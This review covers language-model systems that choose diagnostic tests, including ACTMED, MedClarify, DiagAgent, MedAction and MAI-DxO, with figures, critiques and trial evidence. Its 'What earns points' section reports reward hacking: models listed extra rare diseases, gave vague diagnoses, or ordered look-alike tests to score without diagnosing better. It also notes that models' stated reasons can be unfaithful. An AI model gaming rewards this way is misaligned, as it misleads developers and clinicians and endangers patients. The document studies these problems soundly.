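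| How the tests were chosen | Hepatitis C: accuracy | Hepatitis C: AUC | Diabetes: accuracy | Diabetes: AUC | Various diseases: accuracy | Various diseases: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTMED | 83.9% | 0.917 | 66.8% | 0.803 | 74.6% | 0.791 |
| Model asked directly at each step | 72.9% | 0.805 | 55.0% | 0.783 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| Three tests chosen at the start | 75.7% | 0.799 | 54.8% | 0.781 | 72.3% | 0.838 |
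| Three tests at random | 65.7% | 0.728 | 58.1% | 0.703 | 64.0% | 0.696 |
| All results | 80.7% | 0.876 | 59.2% | 0.815 | 71.9% | 0.805 |

ACTMED was more accurate than asking the model directly in all three groups. With its stopping rule, it also used fewer than three tests on average. With GPT-4o, the average was 2.67 tests for hepatitis C, 2.27 for diabetes and 1.35 for kidney disease at the loosest setting, and 2.27, 1.69 and 1.04 at the strictest. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The competing methods always used three tests because they had no stopping rule, so the comparison doesn't show that ACTMED's rule is better than a simple confidence cut-off.

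Accuracy was also higher with ACTMED's three tests than with the full set of results, which Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues attribute to leaving out distracting information. The hepatitis C results support this explanation, since ACTMED also ranked patients better, as measured by AUC. For diabetes, however, GPT-4o ranked patients slightly better with all the results (AUC 0.815 against 0.803), as it did for the simulated cases.

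GPT-4o's lower accuracy with the full diabetes data came largely from poor calibration. It gave 96.7% of the women with diabetes a probability above 50%, but only 46.0% of all the women it rated above 50% had the disease. A higher cut-off would remove many of these false alarms without leaving out any tests. Judging from the reported figures, about 35% of the women had diabetes, so a program that called everyone healthy would have been right about 65% of the time. That is more often than GPT-4o with all the results and almost as often as ACTMED.

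Three clinicians and two senior medical students also reviewed ACTMED's choices. They made 450 judgements, which works out at five for each of 90 steps, and found the chosen test and the resulting change in risk reasonable in 94.5% of them. The reviewers judged tests that ACTMED had already proposed. They didn't have to choose a test or reach a diagnosis with and without the system, so the result doesn't measure how well a clinician and ACTMED perform together. Several tests can be reasonable at the same step, so a system that always proposed glucose, body mass index and insulin for suspected diabetes might also have been rated highly. Measuring joint performance would require comparing the diagnoses and test orders of clinicians who use ACTMED with those of clinicians who don't.

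### Probabilities that don't add up

ACTMED asks the language model for each probability separately, which can lead to the inconsistent estimates described earlier. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented patient who has a 20% probability of chronic kidney disease. A high creatinine would raise the probability to 65%, and a normal creatinine would raise it to 22%. Both figures are above 20%, but their average, weighted by the chance of each result, should equal 20%.

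In this example, either creatinine result would leave more entropy than before the test, so the entropy formula would give the test a negative information gain. The divergence formula scores it at 0.134, ahead of sodium at 0.056, and ACTMED proposes it. Creatinine is a sensible test for kidney disease, but part of its score comes from the inconsistency.

Inconsistent probability estimates may also have led the two formulas to choose different tests on real data. The formulas give identical scores when the probabilities are consistent, but accuracy for hepatitis C was 83.9% with divergence and 77.0% with entropy. Chance variation among only ten made-up results could also have contributed. Inconsistent estimates don't necessarily lead to worse choices, since divergence did better in this experiment.

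The instructions for making up results may add to the problem. The researchers told the model to assume that the patient may or may not have the disease, and they wanted a balanced sample of both possibilities. If the model took this to mean even odds for a patient with a 5% probability of disease, positive results on test B would make up 37.5% of the sample instead of 8.25%, and the test would score 0.35 bits instead of 0.09. ACTMED would then overrate the test for the patients who are least likely to need it.

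Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared the overall distribution of the made-up results with that of real results and found a close match for GPT-4o. This is only a partial check, because a program that copied results from randomly chosen patients would also match the overall distribution, but its results would not reflect what was already known about the patient being diagnosed.

The method can also fail with an unsuitable model. Llama-70B often returned the same value in all ten draws, so the program couldn't estimate how uncertain a result was. For hepatitis C, the model's accuracy was 69.9% when ACTMED chose the tests and 79.3% when it had all the test results. The main results come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have superseded, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what ACTMED could do today. A newer model could still give inconsistent probabilities, and ACTMED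 doesn't check for them.

### MedClarify

ACTMED decides whether a patient has one particular disease, but a physician usually has to choose among several. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) apply expected information gain to that problem in *MedClarify*, a system that asks follow-up questions instead of ordering tests. A language model first lists candidate diagnoses with a confidence score for each. It then writes questions that might refute the leading diagnosis, support a less likely one or explore a new possibility. MedClarify asks the question with the highest expected information gain, combines the new scores with the old ones in a Bayesian update, and repeats the process.

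When MedClarify measures uncertainty, related diagnoses add less than unrelated ones. It judges how closely they are related from their codes in the International Classification of Diseases. Suppose a patient has a 45% probability of bacterial pneumonia, 45% of viral pneumonia and 10% of a heart attack. One question would perfectly separate the two pneumonias but reveal nothing about the heart, and another would perfectly separate pneumonia from a heart attack. By ordinary entropy, the first question is better, with a gain of 0.90 bits against 0.47. If the system counted both pneumonias as one diagnosis, the first question would gain nothing and the second would be better. MedClarify's measure falls between these two methods.

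This prevents two names for nearly the same disease from inflating the uncertainty. But diseases with similar codes can need different treatment. Antibiotics help against bacterial pneumonia but not viral pneumonia, so a question that distinguishes the two may matter to the patient even though the adjustment lowers its score.

In one of the study's cases, a 50-year-old man had felt severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. A comparison system that used the same language model but did not score questions asked about breathlessness, leg swelling and pain in the left arm or jaw. It diagnosed acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had recently drunk alcohol, and it correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

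Wong and colleagues ran the system on 469 published cases, mainly with the model Llama 3.3-70B. They first measured how much the model depended on each category of findings by hiding one category at a time and asking for an immediate diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination.

The systems could then ask questions about 170 of the cases, which came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The table shows how much asking questions improved on an immediate diagnosis when one category was hidden.

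| Hidden category | Gain with unscored questions | Gain with MedClarify |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 1.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Imaging | 0.9 points | 23.7 points |

When the researchers hid all the categories at once, MedClarify was 26.9 points more accurate than an immediate diagnosis across the three sets of cases, but only 5.7 points more accurate than asking questions without scoring them. About 21 of the 27 points therefore came from asking questions at all. MedClarify also asked slightly fewer questions (an average of 8.96 per case against 9.81) and was better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 16 points instead of 37. Some of the advantage may come from the Bayesian update rather than the choice of questions.

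The simulated patient made the task easier than a real interview because it gave clear answers drawn from the case record. Real patients can be vague, contradict themselves or not know the answer. They also can't usually supply a missing laboratory value or scan, so in a clinic a physician would have to order tests to answer some of MedClarify's questions.

### Where simulated results come from

A model trained by reinforcement learning needs a result for every test it tries, including tests the patient's physicians never ordered. Researchers have handled these missing results in different ways.

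Qiu and colleagues trained one language model, DiagGym, to generate test results, and used it to train another, DiagAgent, to choose the tests. DiagGym learned from 114,239 hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database. When DiagAgent requests a test, DiagGym writes a result that fits the patient's history, earlier results and final diagnosis, but DiagAgent doesn't see the diagnosis. Three physicians reviewed 100 cases, and at least two of them judged DiagGym's results consistent in 95% of cases, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V3's.

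Hsu and colleagues built 2,896 simulated patients from published case reports. To avoid invented results, they had a language model return only results that appear in each patient's report. If the model under training requests anything else, the simulator replies that the test is unavailable because of equipment maintenance or a lack of specialized staff.

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGES, a simulator that supplies both real and invented test results for pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue. RAGES first searches the case report for the requested result. If it isn't there, RAGES uses a database of how often tissue from 1,629 diseases tests positive for various markers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then writes a result based on these figures and the true diagnosis. RAGES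 drops some low-confidence results at random to imitate failed tests. Its results were correct 84.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for DeepSeek-R1 without the database or the diagnosis.

A simulator that receives the true diagnosis may produce test results that match it too often. Suppose test B detects 70% of sick patients in reality but 95% in the simulation. A model trained on the simulation would learn that a negative result lowers the probability of disease from 30% to 2.2%, when the correct figure is 11.9%. With a treatment threshold of 10%, it would wrongly advise against treatment after every negative result, and 90 of every 1,000 patients tested would have the disease and go untreated. Reviewers who check whether results are consistent with the case could easily miss this error, because simulated results with too few false negatives look more consistent than real ones.

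Invented test results do less harm in ACTMED than in DiagGym. In ACTMED, they affect only which test ranks first, and the clinician enters a real result before the system updates the diagnosis. In DiagGym, researchers train the model on invented results and later use such results to grade it.

MedAction's "unavailable" replies cause a different problem. Its main version instructs the model to treat an unavailable test as a reason to consider other diagnoses. But a broken CT scanner in a hospital doesn't change how likely it is that a patient has a lung clot. The reply is informative in a collection of case reports, because a report on a lung clot would almost certainly mention the scan that found it. A model could learn to use this clue, do well on simulated patients and then abandon correct diagnoses in a hospital where equipment is out of order.

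### What earns points

DiagAgent earns points for a correct diagnosis, relevant tests and finishing in few turns. Qiu and colleagues examined the effect of the points for tests by leaving them out. With points only for the diagnosis, their largest model was 58.3% accurate and scored 35.4 out of 100 for agreement with the tests in the reference record. Adding points for tests raised accuracy to 62.7% and agreement to 43.7. Like MedRIA's bonus, these points reward the model for choosing what physicians chose.

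The main version of MedAction learned by imitating stronger models. Hsu and colleagues had those models work through the simulated cases and kept the parts in which the leading diagnosis stayed close to the correct one and changed for reasons related to the tests. Training on ideal sequences taken from the case reports didn't help. Every test in those sequences gives a useful result, and the trained model got stuck when a test was unavailable or inconclusive.

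A later version was trained by reinforcement learning. It gains 1 point for a correct diagnosis and up to 0.4 for ordering tests that appear in the report. A test earns credit only if the model's next diagnosis is no further from the truth than its previous one, as measured on a map of related diseases. With this condition, the diagnosis moved away from the truth after 4.6% of tests, down from 15.2%, and accuracy changed little. But credit depends on how the model interprets the result, so a well-chosen test earns nothing if a false positive misleads the model.

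Hua and colleagues reward the model for putting the correct disease near the top of a short list. If the disease is at position i on a list of n, the reward is:

e^(−i/τ) ÷ [e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ)]

The setting τ controls how steeply the reward falls with position. When the model has only the initial findings, τ is 0.8. On a list of three diseases, the correct one then earns 0.73 points in first place and 0.21 in second. If it is the only disease listed, it earns 1 point. The model gains another 0.1 if a second language model judges that the requested tests could separate the diseases on the list. This bonus rewards requests that look sensible and doesn't measure how much the results would add.

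Models also learned to earn points without diagnosing better, which is called reward hacking. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, the model added rare diseases to every list in case one was correct, or gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. The researchers added a penalty of 0.3 points and rejected answers as too vague if they matched most of a list of similar but wrong diagnoses. When Hsu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, their model ordered tests that resembled the documented ones but served a different purpose, and gave wrong diagnoses in the right organ system. Without an incentive to vary its choices, it also tended to order the same common panels for every patient.

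### What training improves

All three projects report gains, though in different parts of the task.

| System | Source of results | Main rewards | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagAgent | DiagGym, which receives the diagnosis | Correct diagnosis, relevant tests, few turns | Accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 34.9% to 62.7% |
| MedAction, reinforcement-learning version | Case report, or "unavailable" | Correct diagnosis, documented tests that don't lead the model astray | Accuracy on the MedR-Bench cases rose from 46% to 77% |
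| Model by Hua and colleagues | Case report, database and a language model that receives the diagnosis | Correct disease high on a short list, tests that could separate the candidates | Correct disease on the initial list in 64.8% of cases, against 49.3% for a larger untrained model |

DiagAgent's accuracy of 62.7% comes from cases in which DiagGym supplied the test results, so the model may have benefited from familiarity with the simulator's patterns. Qiu and colleagues also tested single steps on real records. The test DiagAgent proposed next appeared in the rest of the patient's record 68.5% of the time, while general models such as GPT-4o scored below 30%. On cases from other sources, its lead was smaller, at 65.3% against 52.1% for GPT-4o. In full simulated work-ups of those cases, it diagnosed 63.8% correctly, compared with 60.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

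Hua and colleagues independently tested DiagAgent on their pathology cases. Its final diagnosis was correct 36.9% of the time, compared with 45.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, a larger general model without DiagAgent's training. DiagAgent had learned mainly from emergency and intensive-care patients, so its skill may not carry over to a very different specialty.

A model can also reach the correct diagnosis but miss urgent steps in the patient's care. In one simulated case, a woman with dangerously unstable circulation had a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. DiagAgent, which Qiu and colleagues had trained only to diagnose, ordered a pregnancy test and an ultrasound and quickly found the cause, but it didn't call for resuscitation or alert the surgeons.

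In MedAction, a clinician reviewed work-ups of 100 difficult cases without knowing which model had produced each one. The imitation-trained model diagnosed 66% of the cases correctly, compared with 44% for the same model before this training. The share of redundant tests fell from 49.1% to 18.4%, and the share of appropriate tests rose from 39.9% to 66.5%. In this one clinician's judgment, training improved both the diagnoses and the choice of tests. On the full set of 300 difficult cases, GPT-5.4, which had no such training, diagnosed 82% correctly, compared with 69% for the imitation-trained model.

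Hua and colleagues' model improved most at listing possible diseases. With 7 billion parameters, it included the correct disease more often than the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which did so in 62.4% of cases. But after the test results arrived, its final diagnosis was correct in only 38.2% of cases, compared with 45.0% for the larger model. Hua and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of ruling diseases out. A model can therefore learn to request sensible tests without learning to interpret the results equally well.

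One approach, described in *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, uses one language model to choose the tests and another to weigh the evidence and decide when to stop. The combined system was more accurate than comparable systems and needed fewer steps.

### Stated reasons

Many of these systems give a reason for each test. MedAction's main version has to list possible diagnoses, name the most important open question and state the purpose of each test it orders. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations often don't reflect the process that produced the answer, so a clinician who takes this text as an account of how the model chose may be misled. For example, a model might order a chest scan because such scans are common in its training data, and then write a plausible explanation about a suspected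 clot.

ACTMED's choice is easier to check because it follows from numbers the clinician can inspect. If creatinine scores 0.134 and sodium 0.056, the clinician can see which made-up results and probabilities led to those scores, and reject any that are implausible. In the kidney example, a clinician could notice that a normal creatinine result shouldn't raise the risk. But the instructions require the model to return each probability as a number without an explanation, so the clinician can't see why it gave 65% rather than 45%.

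Hsu and colleagues check whether a model's words are consistent with its actions. They look at which diagnoses the model added or dropped after a test, and measure how closely those diagnoses are linked to the test on a map of medical knowledge. If a model orders a thyroid test and then drops a bone fracture from its list, the change probably didn't come from the result. Models trained on data filtered with this measure made fewer unexplained changes.

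An explanation that matches the model's choice of test doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the choice, because a model can learn to write explanations that fit its actions. A more direct check would be to remove the finding the model cites and ask again. If the model cited breathlessness but still orders a chest scan when that finding is removed, breathlessness probably wasn't the deciding reason.

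## Do these systems choose tests better than physicians, and do patients benefit?

Most of the experiments described so far compared one program with another. To learn whether a system chooses tests better than a physician, researchers have to give both the same patients, let each order tests freely, and record the orders as well as the diagnoses. Microsoft has done this with simulated patients in two studies of a system called MAI-DxO, the first in 2025 and the second published in *Science* in October 2026.

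### The benchmark

Nori and colleagues built their benchmark, SDBench, by reworking 304 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching series, whose cases are chosen for their difficulty. One begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. She has not improved on antimicrobial drugs. The physician or program has to request all other information.

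A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file, including the correct diagnosis, and answers the requests. It follows rules that physicians wrote and gives only what a clinician could learn from the question asked or the test ordered, so it reports the findings of a scan but doesn't interpret them. It also turns down vague requests, such as "blood work" instead of a particular blood test.

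Physicians and programs often asked for tests that the patient's own doctors had never done. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which hinted that the test would not lead to the diagnosis, much like MedAction's replies about broken equipment. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a result that fit the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. A panel of physicians checked 508 replies for hints, flagged eight, and agreed after discussion that none had given away the diagnosis.

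Another model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the core disease is right and treatment would stay largely the same. To check the Judge, Microsoft's own physicians graded 112 diagnoses. They disagreed with it on five, and in four of those they thought its grading was too strict.

A program also prices each test by matching it with a billing code and looking up what a large US health system charged for it in 2023. A visit to the physician costs $300 and covers all the questions asked in a row, but it ends when the player orders a test. The total therefore depends partly on the order of the requests as well as their number. Six questions in a row cost $300, while the same six would cost $1,800 if the player ordered a test between each question and the next.

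### The simulated panel

MAI-DxO is short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. It has no medical model of its own. It is a set of instructions that makes one general-purpose language model play five physicians, who discuss the case before each step:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best separate those diagnoses.
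- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be equally informative, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel then asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis. In one version, a separate program prices each new order and keeps a running total, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing what they cost.

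These roles divide up the probabilities, benefits and costs in Pathfinder's calculation, but the 2025 system has no formula like ACTMED's for combining them. The language model estimates how well a test would separate the diagnoses, so its probabilities may not be consistent. The system also stops proposing tests once it reaches a level of certainty, whether or not further tests could change the treatment.

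One case illustrates what the panel adds. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's model o3 suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. From the first round, o3 with the panel considered poisons available in the hospital. It asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering anything, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis, and the whole work-up cost $795.

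### The first results

Twenty-one physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, took part in the 2025 study. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, typing their requests to the Gatekeeper. They could not use search engines, chatbots or other reference sources, because the published cases are online. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests.

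| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with the panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The programs' figures cover all 304 cases. On the 56 cases that the physicians saw, o3 with the panel was right 83.9% of the time. The best physician reached 41%, so easier cases do not explain the system's lead.

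It's harder to tell how much of MAI-DxO's lead comes from choosing better tests. Physicians won't diagnose a disease they have never heard of, whatever tests they order, and a language model is trained on text about far more diseases than any generalist has read about. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have physicians diagnose from the results MAI-DxO collected, and have MAI-DxO diagnose from the results the physicians collected. If the physicians did much better with the system's results than with their own, the choice of tests would be the reason.

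Comparing o3 alone with o3 plus the panel is more informative, because the underlying model is the same in both. The panel cut the cost by 40% without a budget and by about 70% with one. Accuracy hardly changed, and the small gain without a budget could be due to chance. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, with the largest gains for weaker models.

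Nori and colleagues also measured how much money MAI-DxO saves by waiting for each result before ordering the next test. It normally orders up to three tests at once, to spare patients repeated visits and delays. When it ordered one at a time on the 56 cases, it was still right 83.9% of the time, and the average cost fell by about a fifth, from $5,084 to $3,991. That saving doesn't account for the added delay. Three tests that could share one blood sample may need three blood draws and three waits when ordered one at a time.

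The benchmark also stops counting costs at the final diagnosis, even if that diagnosis is wrong. A real patient with the wrong diagnosis would probably return for more tests, so the benchmark understates the eventual cost of any approach that is often wrong. The physicians were wrong in about 80% of their attempts, and their average cost of $2,963 would be higher if each work-up had continued until it reached the right answer.

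### The 2026 study

Unlike in the earlier comparison, physicians in the *Science* study could consult reference materials. Microsoft also added more typical emergency cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of visits to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard journal cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. Physicians without references diagnosed 22% of the hard cases correctly, according to 박's Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). Textbooks and web searches therefore account for 14 of the 61 percentage points between unaided physicians and the system.

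The system's lead shrank from 47 points on the hard cases to 33 on the emergency ones, mostly because the physicians did better. The panel also seems to matter less in emergency cases. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French report on the study, says that MAI-DxO brought limited gains in emergencies and that its performance depended heavily on the underlying model. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and attributes much of the improvement to stronger models. This fits the 2025 results, where the panel improved accuracy much more for weak models than for o3. As models improve, the reason to add a panel may increasingly be its effect on spending.

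Accounts of the new savings differ. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, writes that MAI-DxO cost a half to a third as much as physicians and needed fewer tests and procedures. 박 gives the same fractions but compares the cost with that of existing systems. In 2025, the budgeted version cost 81% as much as the physicians and about 30% as much as o3 alone. The new figure would therefore be a large improvement on the 2025 result if Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with physicians, but no improvement if the comparison was with models without the panel.

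### Objections to the comparison

The headline of The Stack's article on the 2025 version, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, raises the question of whether the system was finding zebras rather than recognizing horses. In medical slang, a zebra is a rare disease that a doctor suspects when a common one, a horse, is more likely. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms because none of their patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint.

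On such cases, a system that suspects a serious disease risks only the cost of unnecessary tests. Suppose it ordered test B from the running example for all 1,000 clinic patients with a common complaint, only ten of whom had the disease. The test would find seven of the ten and raise about 50 false alarms among the other 990. SDBench has no patients like those 990, so it would reward the system for finding the seven and ignore the false alarms, except for the price of the tests.

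The emergency cases partly address this objection because they come from ordinary hospital work. They may not address it fully, because 박 describes them as emergency admissions. If that is right, the set leaves out people whom the hospital examined and sent home, for whom false alarms matter most.

Another objection is that the physicians were generalists working alone on cases that a specialist or a team would normally handle. In 2025, Nori and colleagues replied that no single doctor could master the whole range, and asked whether such a system should be compared with one physician or an entire hospital team. The 2026 study did not make the comparison with a team. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that its physicians were not specialists working together. The benchmark, SDBench, also has no option to refer the patient. A family doctor who recognized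 a probable blood cancer and sent the patient to a haematologist would be right to do so in practice, but would score nothing without naming the cancer.

The 2026 study lifted the ban on reference materials, which had kept physicians from working as they normally do, but they still had to work through a simulation. Their 47% accuracy is probably lower than that of doctors in ordinary emergency care, where it would mean that most patients leave with the wrong diagnosis. Some of the errors probably come from the format, since a physician who types questions to a program can't see that a patient is pale, breathless or in pain. This is much less of a disadvantage for a language model, because it normally works with text.

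The invented test results may also distort the comparison. Both sides get them from the same Gatekeeper, which makes the comparison fairer, and reviewers found no leaks of the diagnosis. But the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so its invented results, like DiagGym's, may include too few false negatives. That would raise everyone's accuracy, especially for those who order many tests that the original doctors did not. Using hospital records doesn't solve this problem, because they contain no results for tests that nobody did.

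The prices come from one US health system. Nori and colleagues argue that they still allow a comparison because the same prices apply to everyone. That is true for a comparison in dollars, but a different price list could change which approach is cheaper. Dollars also leave out pain, risk and delay, which the researchers say a practical system would have to consider. A biopsy and a scan may cost the same but affect the patient very differently. According to 박, Microsoft plans to give researchers the benchmark's evaluation code and its method of estimating costs, which would let a hospital repeat the comparison with its own prices.

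Even if all these objections were resolved, both studies would still compare the system with a physician, rather than comparing physicians who use the system with physicians who don't. In a clinic, the system would propose tests and a physician would decide. On the emergency cases, the system was wrong 20% of the time and physicians 53%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 11% of cases. A pair that always recognized the right answer when either had it would then be right 89% of the time. A physician who ignored the system would still be right 47% of the time, and one who abandoned correct diagnoses because of bad advice would do worse. A hospital can't use the separate accuracy figures to predict which of these results it would get.

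### Common diseases, one step at a time

A poor list of possible diagnoses early in the work-up is likely to lead to poor choices of tests. In *ASCENT* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues measure the quality of the list at each step, using common conditions instead of rare ones.

The researchers started with 1,238 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination and divided each into the sections of a patient record, such as the history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging. For every section, clinicians wrote down or checked which diagnoses a doctor should suspect at that point. This produced 3,078 problems, of which they kept 305 for testing.

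The score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's diagnoses that match the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference diagnoses that the model listed. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If a model lists four diagnoses and two of them match a reference list of three, its precision is 50%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 0.57.

| Model | First step | Second step | Third step onward | Overall |
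|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on ASCENT | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Nearly every model did worst at the first step, when it had only the complaint and the history. This is when a system like MAI-DxO has to choose its first tests. Training on ASCENT helped mainly by making the lists of diagnoses more precise, not by adding diagnoses the model had missed.

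The scores need careful interpretation because a model also loses credit for being more specific than the reference. If the reference is "respiratory disorder", the answer "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" counts as an error, even if the patient turns out to have that disease. This may be one reason why GPT-5.2 scored below o3-mini, an older and smaller model. Choi and colleagues write that health professionals readily pick up early clues, but they did not give the problems to physicians, so the weaknesses they found in the models do not show that physicians are better.

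In these tests, the models received the correct list of suspected diagnoses from every earlier step. Choi and colleagues then had each model continue from its own earlier lists, as it would have to in practice. The overall score of o3-mini fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and that of the trained Qwen model from 0.54 to 0.01. o3-mini produced 275 wrong lists and corrected none of them at a later step. The researchers conclude that errors carry over from step to step and that this is a fundamental obstacle to clinical use.

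Other results in the same study make that explanation doubtful. The score of o3-mini fell by 0.52 even at the first scored step, where there is no earlier list to carry over. In a separate experiment on 75 cases, the researchers replaced only the most recent list with a wrong one, and o3-mini's score fell by at most 0.05. Something other than inherited errors must have lowered the scores, perhaps a difference in how the models received the cases or wrote their answers. MAI-DxO also works from its own earlier conclusions, yet it reached about 80% accuracy on much harder cases. One of its five roles is to challenge the leading diagnosis. Carrying an early mistake forward is a real risk, but the collapse in ASCENT scores probably overstates it.

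ASCENT also supplies the findings in a fixed order, so the models never choose a test. It measures a skill needed to choose tests, and it covers common diseases that are mostly missing from SDBench.

### Real patients in past records

A study published in *Science* in April 2026 came closer to practice by using the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Harvard researchers gave the charts to o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, according to M3 Global Research. They graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or close to right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

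With 76 patients, that lead amounts to about nine people. The charts were real, with the gaps and irrelevant details that edited case reports lack, so the result is better evidence about emergency care than a score on journal cases. But hospital staff had already chosen the questions and tests, and the model was given their findings without being able to affect what they did next. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises clinicians to treat such models as an aid until researchers have tested them on patients during their care.

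### Trials that changed which tests physicians ordered

Trials of computer advice on tests began long before language models. *Computer Predictions of Abnormal Test Results* (Tierney, McDonald and colleagues, 1988) reports a trial of one of the simplest kinds in a primary-care practice. When a physician ordered one of eight common tests, the screen displayed the probability that the patient's result would be abnormal. Charges for those tests fell by about 9%.

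The program could only make a physician reconsider a test order. It did not propose tests, so it could reduce overuse but not underuse. The probability of an abnormal result is also an imperfect measure of a test's value, because it doesn't account for what the physician would do with the result.

BloodLink, a Dutch program for ordering blood tests, listed the tests that national guidelines recommended for the reason the physician selected. The physician could then add or remove tests. In *Assessment of Decision Support for Blood Test Ordering in Primary Care*, van Wijk, van der Lei and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned 44 practices with 60 general practitioners to this guideline version or to one that only displayed a short list of common tests. Physicians with the guideline version ordered an average of 5.5 tests per request, 20% fewer than the 6.9 ordered in the other group.

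Neither trial was designed to show whether patients fared better. Ordering fewer tests saves money and spares patients some blood draws, but it could also delay a diagnosis. BloodLink's advice depended only on the reason for testing. It did not estimate the probability of each disease or change its proposal as results came in, so the trial is better evidence for guideline-based lists than for choosing tests step by step.

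The largest recent study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared clinicians who had an AI tool with clinicians who didn't. It covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics that belong to Penda Health, a Kenyan primary-care company. The tool, Penda's AI Consult, uses a language model to check the notes as a clinician writes them. It shows a green, yellow or red signal and explains any concern, and the clinician decides what to do.

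Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. Errors in choosing tests and other investigations fell by about 10%, less than errors in taking the patient's history, which fell by about 32%. AI Consult can flag a missing or unnecessary test, but only after the clinician has made a plan. It does not score the available tests and propose the best one.

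When the clinics followed up, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, which makes any benefit hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a percentage point, a study would need follow-up answers from about 24,000 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same clinician tended to have similar outcomes. Fewer documented errors should lead to better health, but the study was too small to confirm this.

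*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026) tested Google's system AMIE, which interviewed 100 adults by text before their appointments. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers rated its lists about as highly as those of the patients' own physicians, but they found the physicians' plans for further care more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE therefore seems to have been worse at deciding what to do next than at naming possible diseases. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it does not show what effect the interviews had on testing or health.

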